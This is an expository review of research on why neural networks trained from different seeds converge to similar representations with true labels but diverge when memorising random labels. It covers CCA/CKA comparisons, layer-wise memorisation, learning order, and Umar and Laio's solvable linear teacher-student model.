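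Networks take longer to fit random labels, so their weights have more time to move apart. If random labels make the weights move further from their starting point, the final networks might differ more for that reason alone, and true labels that were equally hard to fit might have the same effect. Morcos and colleagues trained both groups for 100 epochs, which equalises the total length of training but not the time spent fitting. Networks with true labels probably reached a low loss early and changed little afterwards.

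The route that training takes, as well as its length, depends on whether the labels are true or random. Gu and Tresp trained VGG11 from ten seeds on each kind of label and tracked the accuracy and the size of the gradients, which determine how far the weights move at each step. With true labels, accuracy rose from the start, and all ten runs followed similar curves. With random labels, training began with what they call a hunting stage, in which the gradients were small and accuracy hardly improved, and then the networks fit the labels rapidly. The curves for these ten runs differed visibly from one another.

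None of the three experiments compares networks whose weights have moved equally far. Gu and Tresp found that similarity declines gradually as more labels are randomised, but this doesn't rule out training time as the cause, because adding random labels would probably lengthen the fitting stage gradually too. A useful test would be to train several networks on true labels for a task that takes as long to fit as random labels. If they still agreed, training time could not be the main cause. Until someone tries this, the experiments show that networks agree more when trained on true labels, but not which difference in training causes this.

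### Why the early layers still match

Work that doesn't use CCA also supports the match between early layers in the 2018 experiment. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* shows mathematically that when a network is trained on random labels and its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the directions along which the first layer's weights vary line up with the directions along which the inputs vary. Experiments on CIFAR-10 found such alignment with both random and real labels. The proposed reason is that a typical filter in the first layer receives only a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which has almost no relation to the label of the whole image. Filters at this stage therefore adapt to the statistics of the images, which are the same for every copy in either group.

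Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different datasets. If early layers change little even when the images change, it is not surprising that they change little when only the labels do.

Several studies also place memorisation in the late layers, where the 2018 groups diverged. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) reports on sixty eleven-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten at each of six levels of label noise. It measures how much accuracy falls when a layer's activations are compressed, and the results suggest that memorisation happens in the final convolutional layers. However, networks trained on fully random labels responded differently to compression even at an early layer. The early layers of the two groups may therefore differ in some respects, even if PWCCA measures them as equally close.

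*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports a particularly clear separation between layers that memorise and layers that don't, in networks trained on random labels with data augmentation. It tested whether a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the true labels, or the random ones, from each layer's activations. In the encoder, the main body of the network, the random labels were no easier to recover than by guessing, and the true labels were easier to recover than before training. In the projector, the layers between the encoder and the output, the random labels became recoverable and the true ones much less so. Augmentation probably matters a great deal here, because a network trained to give many altered versions of a picture the same label must learn to ignore the alterations, whatever the label is. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*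 (2025) cites earlier work by Stephenson and colleagues that also places memorisation mainly in later layers.

### Beyond CIFAR-10

Most of this evidence comes from one dataset of small images. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on images, text and graphs, is the closest thing to a broad replication. One test uses groups of five networks, with a different share of random labels for each group. A measure passes if it scores networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups.

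The score is the area under a precision–recall curve. It is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. Three groups of five networks make 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group, so a random ranking scores about 0.29. The benchmark's main examples, all for the last hidden layer, include these results:

| Network and data | Shares of random labels | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
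|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs (ImageNet100) | 0%, 50%, 75% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT, film reviews (SST2) | 0%, 75%, 100% | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GraphSAGE, linked images (Flickr) | 0%, 25%, 100% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

A high score means that networks in every group are more similar to each other than to networks in other groups. This differs somewhat from the 2018 experiment, in which memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to generalising ones. If pairs of networks trained on true labels ranked as the most similar and all other pairs came in random order, the score would be about 0.6.

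On photographs, the linear CKA results therefore contradict a simple extension of the 2018 result. Networks trained with 75% random labels were more similar to each other than to networks trained with cleaner labels. However, they still shared some true labels, which could explain their similarity, and the image test did not include networks trained on fully random labels.

For BERT, a language model, the result depends heavily on the measure. PWCCA did no better than chance. CKA scored 0.59, about what one would expect if a single group stood out, but the score doesn't show whether one did, or which. Aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one representation to match the other before comparing them, separated the three groups almost perfectly (0.99). A much cruder statistic, which measures only how tightly a network's activations bunch around their average direction, did nearly as well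 (0.96). Memorising may give BERT's last layer a recognisable overall shape without making two copies arrange the same sentences in the same way. All these copies also started from networks already trained on large amounts of text, so they had learned a great deal before being trained on random labels.

The graph results vary most. On a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, CKA was 1.00 for three architectures, while on a smaller citation graph it was between 0.24 and 0.43. Networks with different seeds also received different random labels in this test. The agreement among networks trained on fully random labels on the larger graph must therefore come from the inputs, the architecture or some general effect of training on random labels, rather than from memorising the same labels. In the other comparisons too, networks trained on random labels can resemble each other for reasons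 unrelated to what they memorised.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) report the clearest exception to the 2018 pattern in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They trained ten copies of a network on the same partly random labels and measured how well nearest neighbours in one copy predicted those in another. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbour in copy A, then that neighbour's rank among the image's neighbours in copy B. The average rank, scaled by the number of images, is called the information imbalance. It is close to 0 if the nearest neighbour in A is usually among the nearest in B, and close to 1 if the two copies are unrelated.

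The experiments used networks with one hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In very large networks, the imbalance between the last hidden layers of different copies approached zero at every level of label noise tested in this comparison. But the outputs, measured just before the softmax, agreed closely only when the labels were clean, and the remaining difference depended on the amount of noise.

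So copies can agree closely in their last hidden layer and still disagree in their outputs, contrary to what the 2018 experiment would suggest. The networks' size may be one reason, which raises the separate question of how width affects memorising networks. These comparisons also used only partial label noise. Umar and colleagues trained networks to memorise fully random labels on MNIST and compared them with random features, a hidden layer left at its random initial weights. In the larger networks, the trained layer contained less information than the untrained one, by the same nearest-neighbour measure, and a classifier for the true digits performed worse on top of it.

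## Why true labels lead different runs to the same solution

Generalising networks resemble each other more than memorising ones do, which Morcos and colleagues remark is to be expected "since generalizing networks are more constrained". They don't explain what the extra constraint is. It can't come from the training labels, because random labels fix the outputs on the training images just as tightly as true labels do.

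True labels leave as many functions to choose from as random labels do. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can be labelled in 10^10,000 ways, and each is compatible with any labelling of the training images. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a network with about 123,000 weights that can produce any combination of training and test labels.

The difference between generalising and memorising networks must lie in how training selects among the functions that fit the training data. A generalising network has to label most test images correctly, which rules out nearly all the possible labellings of those images. But training doesn't use the test images, so this requirement can't affect which function is selected.

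### A toy case with four possible answers

Take inputs of three bits, so that there are only eight, and let the correct output be the first bit. The training set contains six of the eight inputs, and 011 and 111 are missing. Four functions fit the training set:

| Function | Output for 011 | Output for 111 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | copy the first bit |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 if the first bit is 1 or both others are |
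| C | 0 | 0 | copy the first bit, but give 0 if all three are 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | copy the first bit, but flip it if both others are 1 |

Function A reads one bit and the others read all three. Suppose that training favours simple functions, so that a run ends at A with probability 0.85 and at B, C and D with probability 0.05 each. Two independent runs then reach the same function with probability

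0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73

If training had no preference, the probability would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The training set fixes six outputs in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the preference. The weights are invented for illustration.

Random labels usually leave no simple rule that fits. There are 64 ways to label the six training inputs, and only eight of them fit a rule that reads at most one bit: two constant rules, three that copy a bit and three that invert one. With the other 56 labellings, every function that fits needs two or three bits, so a preference for reading few bits does less to single out one function. With 50,000 images, random labels practically never fit a simple rule by chance.

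The favoured rule doesn't have to be correct. If the real rule were D, the training set would be the same, and two runs would still agree 73% of the time, mostly on the wrong answer. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and Simon and colleagues list both common inductive biases and common representations among the universal phenomena of deep learning.

### Agreement on wrong answers

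If networks agreed only because they were right, they should scatter when they are wrong. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet from different random starts. For each image x they computed the largest share of the N copies that chose the same class:

a(x) = max over classes k of (number of copies that choose k for x) / N

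The copies classified the images in almost the same way, including the images they got wrong. Independent classifiers of the same accuracy would have agreed much less.

The researchers also tried images that belonged to none of the network's classes, such as photographs of indoor scenes from another dataset, generated images and random pixels. Agreement was always higher than if each copy had picked a class at random, and it rose as the images became more natural and more like the training images. Some of this agreement could arise because all copies overuse the same few classes on unfamiliar images, which the comparison with random choice doesn't account for. Even so, correctness can't explain agreement on images with no correct class, so the copies must have picked up a common way of extending what they learned.

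### Why shared patterns come first

The gradient suggests where such a preference comes from. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, split it into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. For the weight that connects unit β in the last hidden layer to class α, the part that depends on the labels is

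−average over all training images x of P(α|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)

Here P(α|x) is 1 if the training label of x is α and 0 otherwise, φ_β(x) is the unit's activation on x, and φ̄_β is its average activation over all images. The other part is close to zero at the start of training, because an untrained network gives every class about the same probability.

Suppose that a unit has activation 1 on each of the 5,000 frogs in CIFAR-10's training set and 0 on the other 45,000 images, so its average activation is 0.1. With true labels, each frog contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the sum for the class "frog", and the average over all 50,000 images is 0.09 (ignoring the minus sign). With shuffled labels, the 5,000 images labelled "frog" include about 500 real frogs, which contribute 0.9 each, and about 4,500 other images, which contribute −0.1 each. These contributions cancel except for a chance remainder,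 which typically leaves an average of around 0.0004, more than 200 times smaller than with true labels.

No untrained unit detects frogs this well, but the same calculation applies to weaker detectors, with smaller numbers. When many images of a class share a feature, they push a weight in the same direction, whereas images with random labels push it in conflicting directions.

Stephenson and colleagues saw the consequence in VGG-16, a convolutional network, which they trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 after randomising half the labels. The network first assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true class, although training was pushing it towards the wrong one, because the patterns it had learned from the correctly labelled images also applied to them. It memorised the wrong labels later, and its test accuracy fell. Arpit and colleagues had reported in 2017 that networks learn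 simple patterns first, and the gradient calculation offers a reason for this.

The calculation describes a single network near the start of training, so using it to explain why different networks agree is an inference. A correlation between a class and a common feature, such as ships and blue backgrounds, will show up in almost any large set of randomly initialised units, so training pushes every network strongly towards using it. With random labels, only chance correlations between particular images and particular units remain, and the units differ from seed to seed. A network can separate a frog labelled "truck" from a frog labelled "ship" by using any of many small differences between the two pictures, and which ones it uses probably depends on its starting weights.

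### Do separate runs learn in the same order?

Hacohen and colleagues compared copies of a network throughout training, recording the share of copies that classified each image correctly at each epoch. After a few epochs, either nearly all copies or almost none classified a given image correctly. If the copies had learned independently, these shares would have formed a bell curve around the average accuracy. As accuracy improved, images moved into the group that nearly all copies classified correctly, and once a copy had learned an image, it rarely misclassified it later.

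Averaging an image's share over all epochs gives a score that is high for images learned early. These scores correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks, and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though the two architectures had error rates of 24% and 45%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned harder ones.

The researchers also tested simplicity more directly by replacing all the nonlinear parts of a small convolutional network with linear ones, so that each class score became a weighted sum of the pixel values. The linear version reached 43% accuracy on pictures of small mammals, against 56% for the original. The original first learned roughly the same images as the linear version, then learned others that the linear version never did. This supports the claim that networks prefer simple functions, at least early in training.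 The claim would be circular if simplicity were defined as whatever networks learn first, but this comparison uses linearity as a separate measure.

The common order also doesn't depend on the networks training on the same images. When Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into parts and trained a group of networks on each, the groups learned the shared test images in almost the same order.

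When 100 copies of the same small network were trained on the small-mammal pictures with shuffled labels, they no longer learned the images in a common order. Agreement was measured with a score that is 0 when every image is either right in all copies or wrong in all, and 2 when the share of copies that classify each image correctly follows a bell curve. The score stayed at or below 0.22 during training with true labels, but with random labels it never fell below 1.07 on training images or 1.35 on test images, because the copies had memorised different images at every stage.

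The copies already disagreed about which images they had learned while they were still learning them. Longer training therefore cannot have caused all of the difference between memorising networks, though it may have added to it.

A simpler explanation is that some images are easier than others when the labels are true, while random labels make them all about equally hard, so memorising networks have no order to share. Part of this must be right, but how hard an image is also depends on the learning method. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into one, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When AdaBoost used a trained network's features instead of pixels, its accuracy rose sharply and the correlation dropped to 0.05.

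True labels don't guarantee that networks learn examples in the same order either. Hacohen and colleagues made an artificial dataset of striped patches in twelve classes that differed in orientation and colour. Networks learned it in different orders, and their agreement on test images had partly recovered by the end of training. When the task was to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds, the networks agreed about as often as they would by chance if they learned independently. So the explanation that networks learn shared patterns first applies to data in which some examples are much easier for networks than others. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset without a common order, but the striped patches suggest that networks can also end up fairly similar after learning examples in different orders.

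### What random labels leave unchanged

Random labels may remove the common signal from the gradient, but the early layers of memorising networks still matched as closely as those of generalising ones. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* proves that the first layer's weights line up with the inputs, which explains the match in that layer. The proof relies on symmetry and assumes Gaussian inputs centred on zero and random starting weights that favour no direction.

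1. Use the principal components of the inputs as axes, and suppose that the inputs vary by a different amount along each.
2. Reflect every input along one axis. The distribution of the inputs stays the same because a centred Gaussian is symmetric.
3. The distribution of the starting weights also stays the same. The labels are random and have no connection with the inputs, so the reflection doesn't affect them.
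4. Training must therefore produce the same distribution of first-layer weights as before. But reflecting the inputs also reverses the sign of the trained weights along that axis.
5. If w_i is a unit's weight along the reflected axis and w_j its weight along any other, the average of w_i·w_j must equal the average of −w_i·w_j. Both must be zero.

The weights along different axes are thus uncorrelated, so the weights have the same principal components as the inputs. This holds for any learning rate, any number of classes and any arrangement of later layers. The proof doesn't extend to true labels, because a reflected picture of a frog may no longer look like a frog, but the alignment also appears in experiments with true labels.

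The proof is about the distribution of weights over many units and runs. Two networks share this distribution, whose main directions come from the images, but the proof does not show that they have the same filters. With enough filters, two layers drawn from the distribution should respond to much the same input features, and they would score as similar on a measure such as CCA.

An experiment suggests that much of the layer's usefulness comes from this shared distribution. Drawing the first layer's filters at random from the right distribution sped up training on new images almost as much as pre-training on random labels did. The researchers then used similar statistics to initialise all three convolutional layers of a small network. After 100 training steps on CIFAR-10, it reached 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% for standard initialisation. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56%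 and 53%.

Stephenson and colleagues examined how each layer of VGG-16 grouped the mislabelled images. In the early layers, these images remained grouped by their true class even after the network had memorised the wrong labels. Grouping by the random labels appeared abruptly in the last few layers. To test whether memorisation was located there, the researchers reset only the last convolutional layer's weights to their values from an earlier epoch. The network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached during training. The early layers' gradients were not especially small, so a lack of training signal doesn't explain why these layers kept their grouping.

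Some of these networks' training labels were true, so training still favoured learning the real classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* includes networks trained on fully random labels. It applies a simple classifier, called a probe, to each layer's activations. The probe finds the principal components of the activations for each class, then assigns a new image to the class whose components form the smallest angle with the image's activations.

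Probes built from the true labels reached 95% test accuracy using the last hidden layer of a network that had memorised random labels for MNIST's handwritten digits, although the network's own outputs were no better than chance. For a convolutional network trained on random labels for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the probes reached 69%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, they reached only 4%, where guessing gives 1% and a network trained on true labels scored 37%.

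The probe was trained on the true labels, so the result shows only that the classes could still be recovered after memorisation, not that the network had discovered them. The same probes also worked on untrained networks, though in every network tested at least one layer did better after training. Umar and colleagues had earlier found that a layer trained on random MNIST labels was worse for recognising digits than an untrained one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because their networks had a single hidden layer, and picking the best of several layers gives more chances of finding one that improved with training.

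When 80% of the MNIST labels were random, a probe built from those same corrupted labels reached over 80% test accuracy, while the network itself scored about a third. Memorising networks therefore keep a lot of structure from the images, which plausibly explains what they have in common. The memorised labels mostly affect the late layers, where each run can store them differently.

### Hard tasks, many tasks and simple functions

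Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have proposed more general reasons why networks converge. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) describe one of these, the contravariance principle, in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*: a harder task leaves less room for variation in the solution, so networks that succeed at it must have similar representations.

Random labels are a difficult case for this principle, because networks take longer to fit them than true labels, yet agree less with one another after training on them. A defender could reply that the task that matters is classifying unseen images, which random labels make impossible. That version is more plausible, but for outputs it is true almost by definition, because two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. It also doesn't explain how training finds solutions that work on images it never uses.

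*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes three reasons for convergence among large models:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer to choose from.
- Larger models have the capacity to get closer to the best representation, wherever they start.
- Networks favour simple functions that fit the data, and larger networks do so more strongly.

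The 2018 label experiment kept the number of tasks and the networks' capacity constant, so neither can explain why the generalising networks agreed more in their late layers. A preference for simple functions can explain it if, as in the toy case, a simple function fits the true labels but no simple function fits the random ones. Capacity may still help explain the effect of width, although recalibrated similarity measures have cast doubt on part of the trend among large models.

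### Agreement in the first epoch

Kapoor and colleagues present evidence against explanations based on the task. They trained pairs of ResNet and VGG networks from different seeds, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on ImageNet, and compared them during the first ten epochs. Their main measure, the Procrustes score, is the correlation between two layers' activations after one set has been rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Most of the eventual similarity was present after a single epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The earliest layers started out similar and changed little, in some cases becoming slightly less alike.

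Two networks could match at every stage because they followed the same path towards the final solution. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues also compared snapshots from early in training with fully trained networks. Similarity again rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off. They conclude that the statistics of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training drive convergence much more than the final solution to the task does.

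Their strongest support comes from networks trained without class labels. They trained these networks with MoCo, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, and again most of the similarity appeared in the first epoch. Networks evidently do not need labels to converge, but MoCo still gives every network the same task, with answers that depend on the content of the pictures.

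The timing is weaker evidence against an explanation based on labels than it seems. One epoch on ImageNet covers more than a million labelled images, and Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when within that epoch the similarity arose. If gradients from shared patterns are strongest at the start, as Stephenson and colleagues calculated, true labels should also produce most of the agreement between runs early. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task.

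The 2018 experiment separates the effect of the labels from that of the images more cleanly, because its two groups of networks differed only in their labels. The late layers of the memorising networks were less similar to one another than those of the generalising networks, so the images and the architecture alone can't explain how similar the generalising networks were.

Both findings would fit together if the images and architecture made all networks more similar early in training, and memorising random labels then drove them apart. True labels would only have to leave that early similarity intact. Measuring the similarity of memorising networks' late layers after every epoch, or more often during the first, would test this. A rise followed by a fall would mean that random labels undo an early convergence. If the similarity never rose, the true labels must have been producing the agreement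 from the start.

The available measurements during training are inconclusive. Attri and Guth recorded growing disagreement between memorising networks, but they measured outputs rather than hidden layers, and part of the disagreement may only reflect growing confidence. Hacohen and colleagues found no stage at which memorising networks had learned the same images, but they counted correct answers, which can differ even when the hidden layers are similar.

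## A solvable linear model of signal and noise

None of the explanations so far predicts how closely two trained networks should agree. Umar and Laio derive a formula that does, for simple linear networks that predict a number instead of a class and are each trained on their own examples. Agreement depends on how noisy the target values are and how many examples each network gets.

The answers come from a "teacher", a fixed rule that multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds random noise:

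y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + ε

The teacher's weights are random, with mean zero and variance σ_w², and the noise ε has variance σ_ε². Each input component has variance 1/d, so the noiseless outputs have variance σ_w². The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore SNR = σ_w²/σ_ε².

The two students are networks with one hidden layer and one output. Both learn from the same teacher, but each is trained on its own n examples with its own noise. The ratio α = n/d is the number of examples per input dimension. However many hidden units a student has, its output is a weighted sum of the d input coordinates, so it can fit its training answers exactly only up to α = 1, the interpolation threshold. If the SNR is 0, the answers have nothing to do with the inputs, and a student that fits them has only memorised noise.

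### What one network learns

In an example with a single input dimension, the teacher's weight is 2 and the training inputs are 1 and −1. Noise of 0.3 and −0.1 makes one student's training answers 2.3 and −2.1, so its best-fitting weight is 2.2. The other student's noise is −0.2 and 0.2, and it learns a weight of 1.8. If the inputs are instead 0.1 and −0.1 and the noise stays the same, the first student learns a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 0. The narrower inputs make the noise's effect on the weight ten times as large.

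For training inputs s₁, s₂, … with answers y₁, y₂, …, the best-fitting weight is the sum of the products s_j·y_j divided by λ, the sum of the squares s_j². Putting in the teacher's answers gives

learned weight = w + (s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + …)/λ

The second term has a standard deviation of σ_ε/√λ. So the student learns the signal plus noise divided by the spread of the data.

The same result holds in d dimensions if one uses the principal components of the training inputs as axes. Inputs are uncorrelated along these axes, so the student learns each weight as if the others weren't there. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked this out for a single student, and Umar and Laio build on their solution. Along axis i, the learned weight is

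v_i = w_i + e_i/√λ_i

where λ_i measures the spread of the training inputs along that axis and e_i is noise with variance σ_ε².

Even though every input dimension has the same variance, a finite sample spreads more along some axes than others. When the input dimension is large, the values of λ lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². For α = 2 they run from 0.17 to 5.83. For α = 1.1 the smallest is about 0.0024, and the noise in the weight along that axis is amplified about twentyfold. At α = 1 the smallest values approach zero, and the amplified noise has no upper limit.

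Adding a hidden layer changes little if the starting weights are small. Advani and Saxe found that the hidden units of such a network all come to compute the same weighted sum of the inputs, scaled by a constant that differs between units. The hidden layer then holds only one number for each example, and that number is the network's output up to a constant factor. Representational and functional similarity are therefore the same in this model.

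### How far two networks agree

Take α above 1 first, so that each student has more examples than dimensions. Both learn the teacher's weights plus noise. When one multiplies their weights together and averages, the signal contributes σ_w² and the noise contributes nothing, because the two students' noise is independent. In the average square of one student's weights, however, the noise does count. It adds σ_ε² times the average of 1/λ, which in large dimensions is 1/(α − 1). The correlation between the two students' features is the first average divided by the second:

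ρ = σ_w² / (σ_w² + σ_ε²/(α − 1)) = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

With an SNR of 5 and two examples per dimension (α = 2), this gives a correlation of 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. At α = 1.1 the correlation falls to 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, although the answers are just as noisy. With an SNR of 0 it is 0 for any amount of data, because each student has fitted only its own noise.

Below α = 1, the examples don't cover every dimension. With 100 examples in 200 dimensions, half of the axes have λ = 0, and the training data doesn't constrain the student's weights along them, so many settings of the weights fit the answers exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of which one training reaches. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore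 stay in the space that the training inputs span. Only one exact fit lies in that space, and it has the smallest weights of all the exact fits.

Each student thus learns only the part of the teacher that lies in its own n-dimensional space, and two students with different examples have different spaces. On average they overlap by a share α, which appears as an extra factor in the formula:

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α))

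At α = 0.5 and an SNR of 5, ρ is 2.5/7, or 0.36. Without noise it would be 0.5, so at this sample size the missing dimensions lower ρ more than the noise does.

Umar and Laio's derivation is less direct and assumes that the two training sets have the same principal components, which independent samples don't. Above α = 1 this assumption doesn't affect the result, because each student learns the whole teacher whatever the axes. Below α = 1, their sum runs over the same axes for both students and would give the formula without the factor α. But the factor is correct for independent samples, for the reason just given.

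When the SNR is 5, the two branches together give a correlation that starts near 0 with very few examples, rises to 0.42 at about α = 0.71, falls back to 0 at the threshold α = 1, and then rises towards 1. More data therefore make the students less alike between α = 0.71 and α = 1.

Advani and Saxe's solution also fits the earlier explanation that networks learn shared patterns first. A student learns the weight along an axis in time proportional to 1/λ, so it learns an axis with λ = 4 about 400 times faster than one with λ = 0.01. With an SNR of 5, two students would correlate at 0.95 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second, if both students' data had these spreads. Students therefore learn most of what they have in common early, and much of the noise late. Stopping early should make them more alike, at least near the threshold, but Umar and Laio calculate agreement only for the end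 of training.

### Conditional copula entropy

Umar and Laio introduced conditional copula entropy (CCE) to compare networks with curved, nonlinear representations. Unlike CCA and CKA, which detect linear matches, CCE measures how much information a nearest neighbour in network A gives about distances in network B.

Like the information imbalance in Umar and colleagues' label-noise experiments, CCE starts from the rank in B of each input's nearest neighbour in A, but it measures how concentrated these ranks are instead of averaging them. If the networks are unrelated, every rank is equally likely. If they agree, the ranks pile up near the top of the list. In its exact form,

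CCE(A → B) = −H(c_B | c_A → 0)

where c_A and c_B are the distance ranks in the two networks, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and H is the entropy. To estimate it from N inputs, one sorts the ranks into M bins, with M about √N, and computes

CCE ≈ ln M + Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of ranks in bin i. Ranks spread evenly over all the bins give 0. Ranks spread evenly over the nearer half give ln 2, about 0.69. With 10,000 test inputs and 100 bins, the highest possible score is ln 100, or about 4.6. The two directions can differ, since A's neighbours may predict B's better than the reverse.

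In the linear model, CCE depends only on the correlation:

CCE = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

This function is very flat near zero. A correlation of 0.83 gives a CCE of 0.25, but one of 0.36 gives only about 0.004. On a graph of CCE, two students that agree modestly look almost the same as two that don't agree at all, so CCE is better for showing where agreement rises and falls than for measuring its size.

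Umar and Laio checked the theory against simulations with 200 input dimensions, 100 hidden units and 10,000 test inputs, averaged over 50 repetitions. CCE rose with the SNR on both sides of the threshold and fell to about zero at α = 1, whatever the SNR.

### Nonlinear networks and photographs

The next experiment gave the students ReLU units and kept the linear teacher. These networks had 200 inputs and 20 hidden units, so the first layer had 4,000 weights. Test error peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of weights, and CCE had a sharp minimum at about the same place. As in the linear model, a higher SNR improved agreement on both sides of the minimum. Unlike in the linear model, CCE didn't drop to zero at the minimum, and it stayed higher there when the answers were less noisy.

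Umar and Laio ran the test on real images using CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network with 40 filters in its last convolutional layer. They split the training images in half and trained one network on n images from each half, with n between 100 and 25,000. They replaced a fixed share of the labels with random ones to stand in for a low SNR, and started both networks from the same weights. They then compared the networks' last hidden layers.

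Networks trained with fewer random labels agreed more at both small and large sample sizes. Agreement was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. A fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits gave similar results.

This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 experiment, in which the copies had the same data and different starting weights. Here the starting weights are the same, so they can't drive two networks apart, but they could help keep them similar. Two networks that start from the same weights and end training close to them will resemble each other, whatever either has learned. The experiment didn't include a comparison with different starting weights, so it can't show how much this matters. When the labels are noisy, it also can't separate the effect of different images from that of different label errors. The comparison across noise levels is more informative, because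 the images and starting weights play the same role at every level.

### Equal test error, unequal agreement

Umar and Laio argue that agreement between networks doesn't indicate how well they predict, and the linear model allows an exact check. Above the threshold, the test error (the average squared difference from the noisy answers) is σ_ε²·α/(α − 1). Below it, the error is σ_w²(1 − α) + σ_ε²/(1 − α). The following table compares a weak signal with a stronger one, with the noise variance set to 1.

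| Examples per dimension, α | Correlation, SNR 1 | Test error, SNR 1 | Correlation, SNR 5 | Test error, SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.50 | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 3.63 | 0.42 | 4.83 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 11.00 | 0.33 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.11 |

At α = 2, both groups have a test error of 2, but the correlation is 0.50 in one and 0.83 in the other. At α = 0.5, the group with the lower error is also less aligned. Umar and Laio note both patterns and also found them in the ReLU networks.

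Much of this comes from how the error is scaled. The answers have a variance of 2 when the SNR is 1 and 6 when it is 5. A network that always answered 0 would therefore have an error of 2 on the first task, exactly the same as the trained students at α = 2. It would have an error of 6 on the second task, where the students' error is two thirds lower. At α = 0.5, the supposedly better group does worse than always answering 0. If we instead subtract the unavoidable noise from the error and divide the result by σ_w², this ratio alone determines the correlation above the threshold.

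A more convincing case is one where only the amount of data changes. At an SNR of 5, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the test error from 4.50 to 4.83, but also increases the correlation from 0.36 to 0.42. Because the task and the noise are the same in both rows, rescaling cannot remove the mismatch. The extra examples make the students' spaces overlap more, which helps the students agree even though the added noise makes each of them less accurate. The effect is modest and occurs in a narrow range, but it shows that agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

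Braun (2025) supports the general point with a different analysis, in which a network's generalisation error doesn't determine whether its representations reflect the task. Representations are much more constrained in networks that tolerate noise in their weights.

Umar and Laio also trained a linear and a ReLU student on the same data with an SNR of 5. The linear student had the lower test error at almost every sample size, which is unsurprising because the teacher was linear. But the ReLU student's hidden layer predicted neighbours in the linear student's layer better than the reverse. Umar and Laio conclude that a network can perform better and still learn less informative representations.

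That may hold only in a weak sense of "informative". The linear student's layer should hold a single number per input, because its starting weights were small, while the ReLU student has 20 units that can respond to different things. A layer that keeps more of the input will tend to predict one that keeps less, even if the extra information is useless. The task requires only the answer, so a student that discards everything else can still solve it.

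### The same random labels from different starting weights

The formula gives memorising networks a correlation of 0 only because each student has its own noise. It doesn't explain what Morcos and colleagues found, because their memorising networks all had the same images and the same random labels.

Two linear students trained on the same data share the noise as much as the signal. Starting from weights near zero, both reach the same exact fit, the one Hastie and colleagues identify, so their correlation is 1 even at an SNR of 0. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* that a network with one hidden layer also reaches exactly that fit from suitable starting weights, and that a wide one with properly scaled random starting weights ends up close to it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*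 (2025) finds that stochastic gradient descent perfectly aligns all networks in a class of deep linear networks, even if one network's inputs are an invertible linear map of another's.

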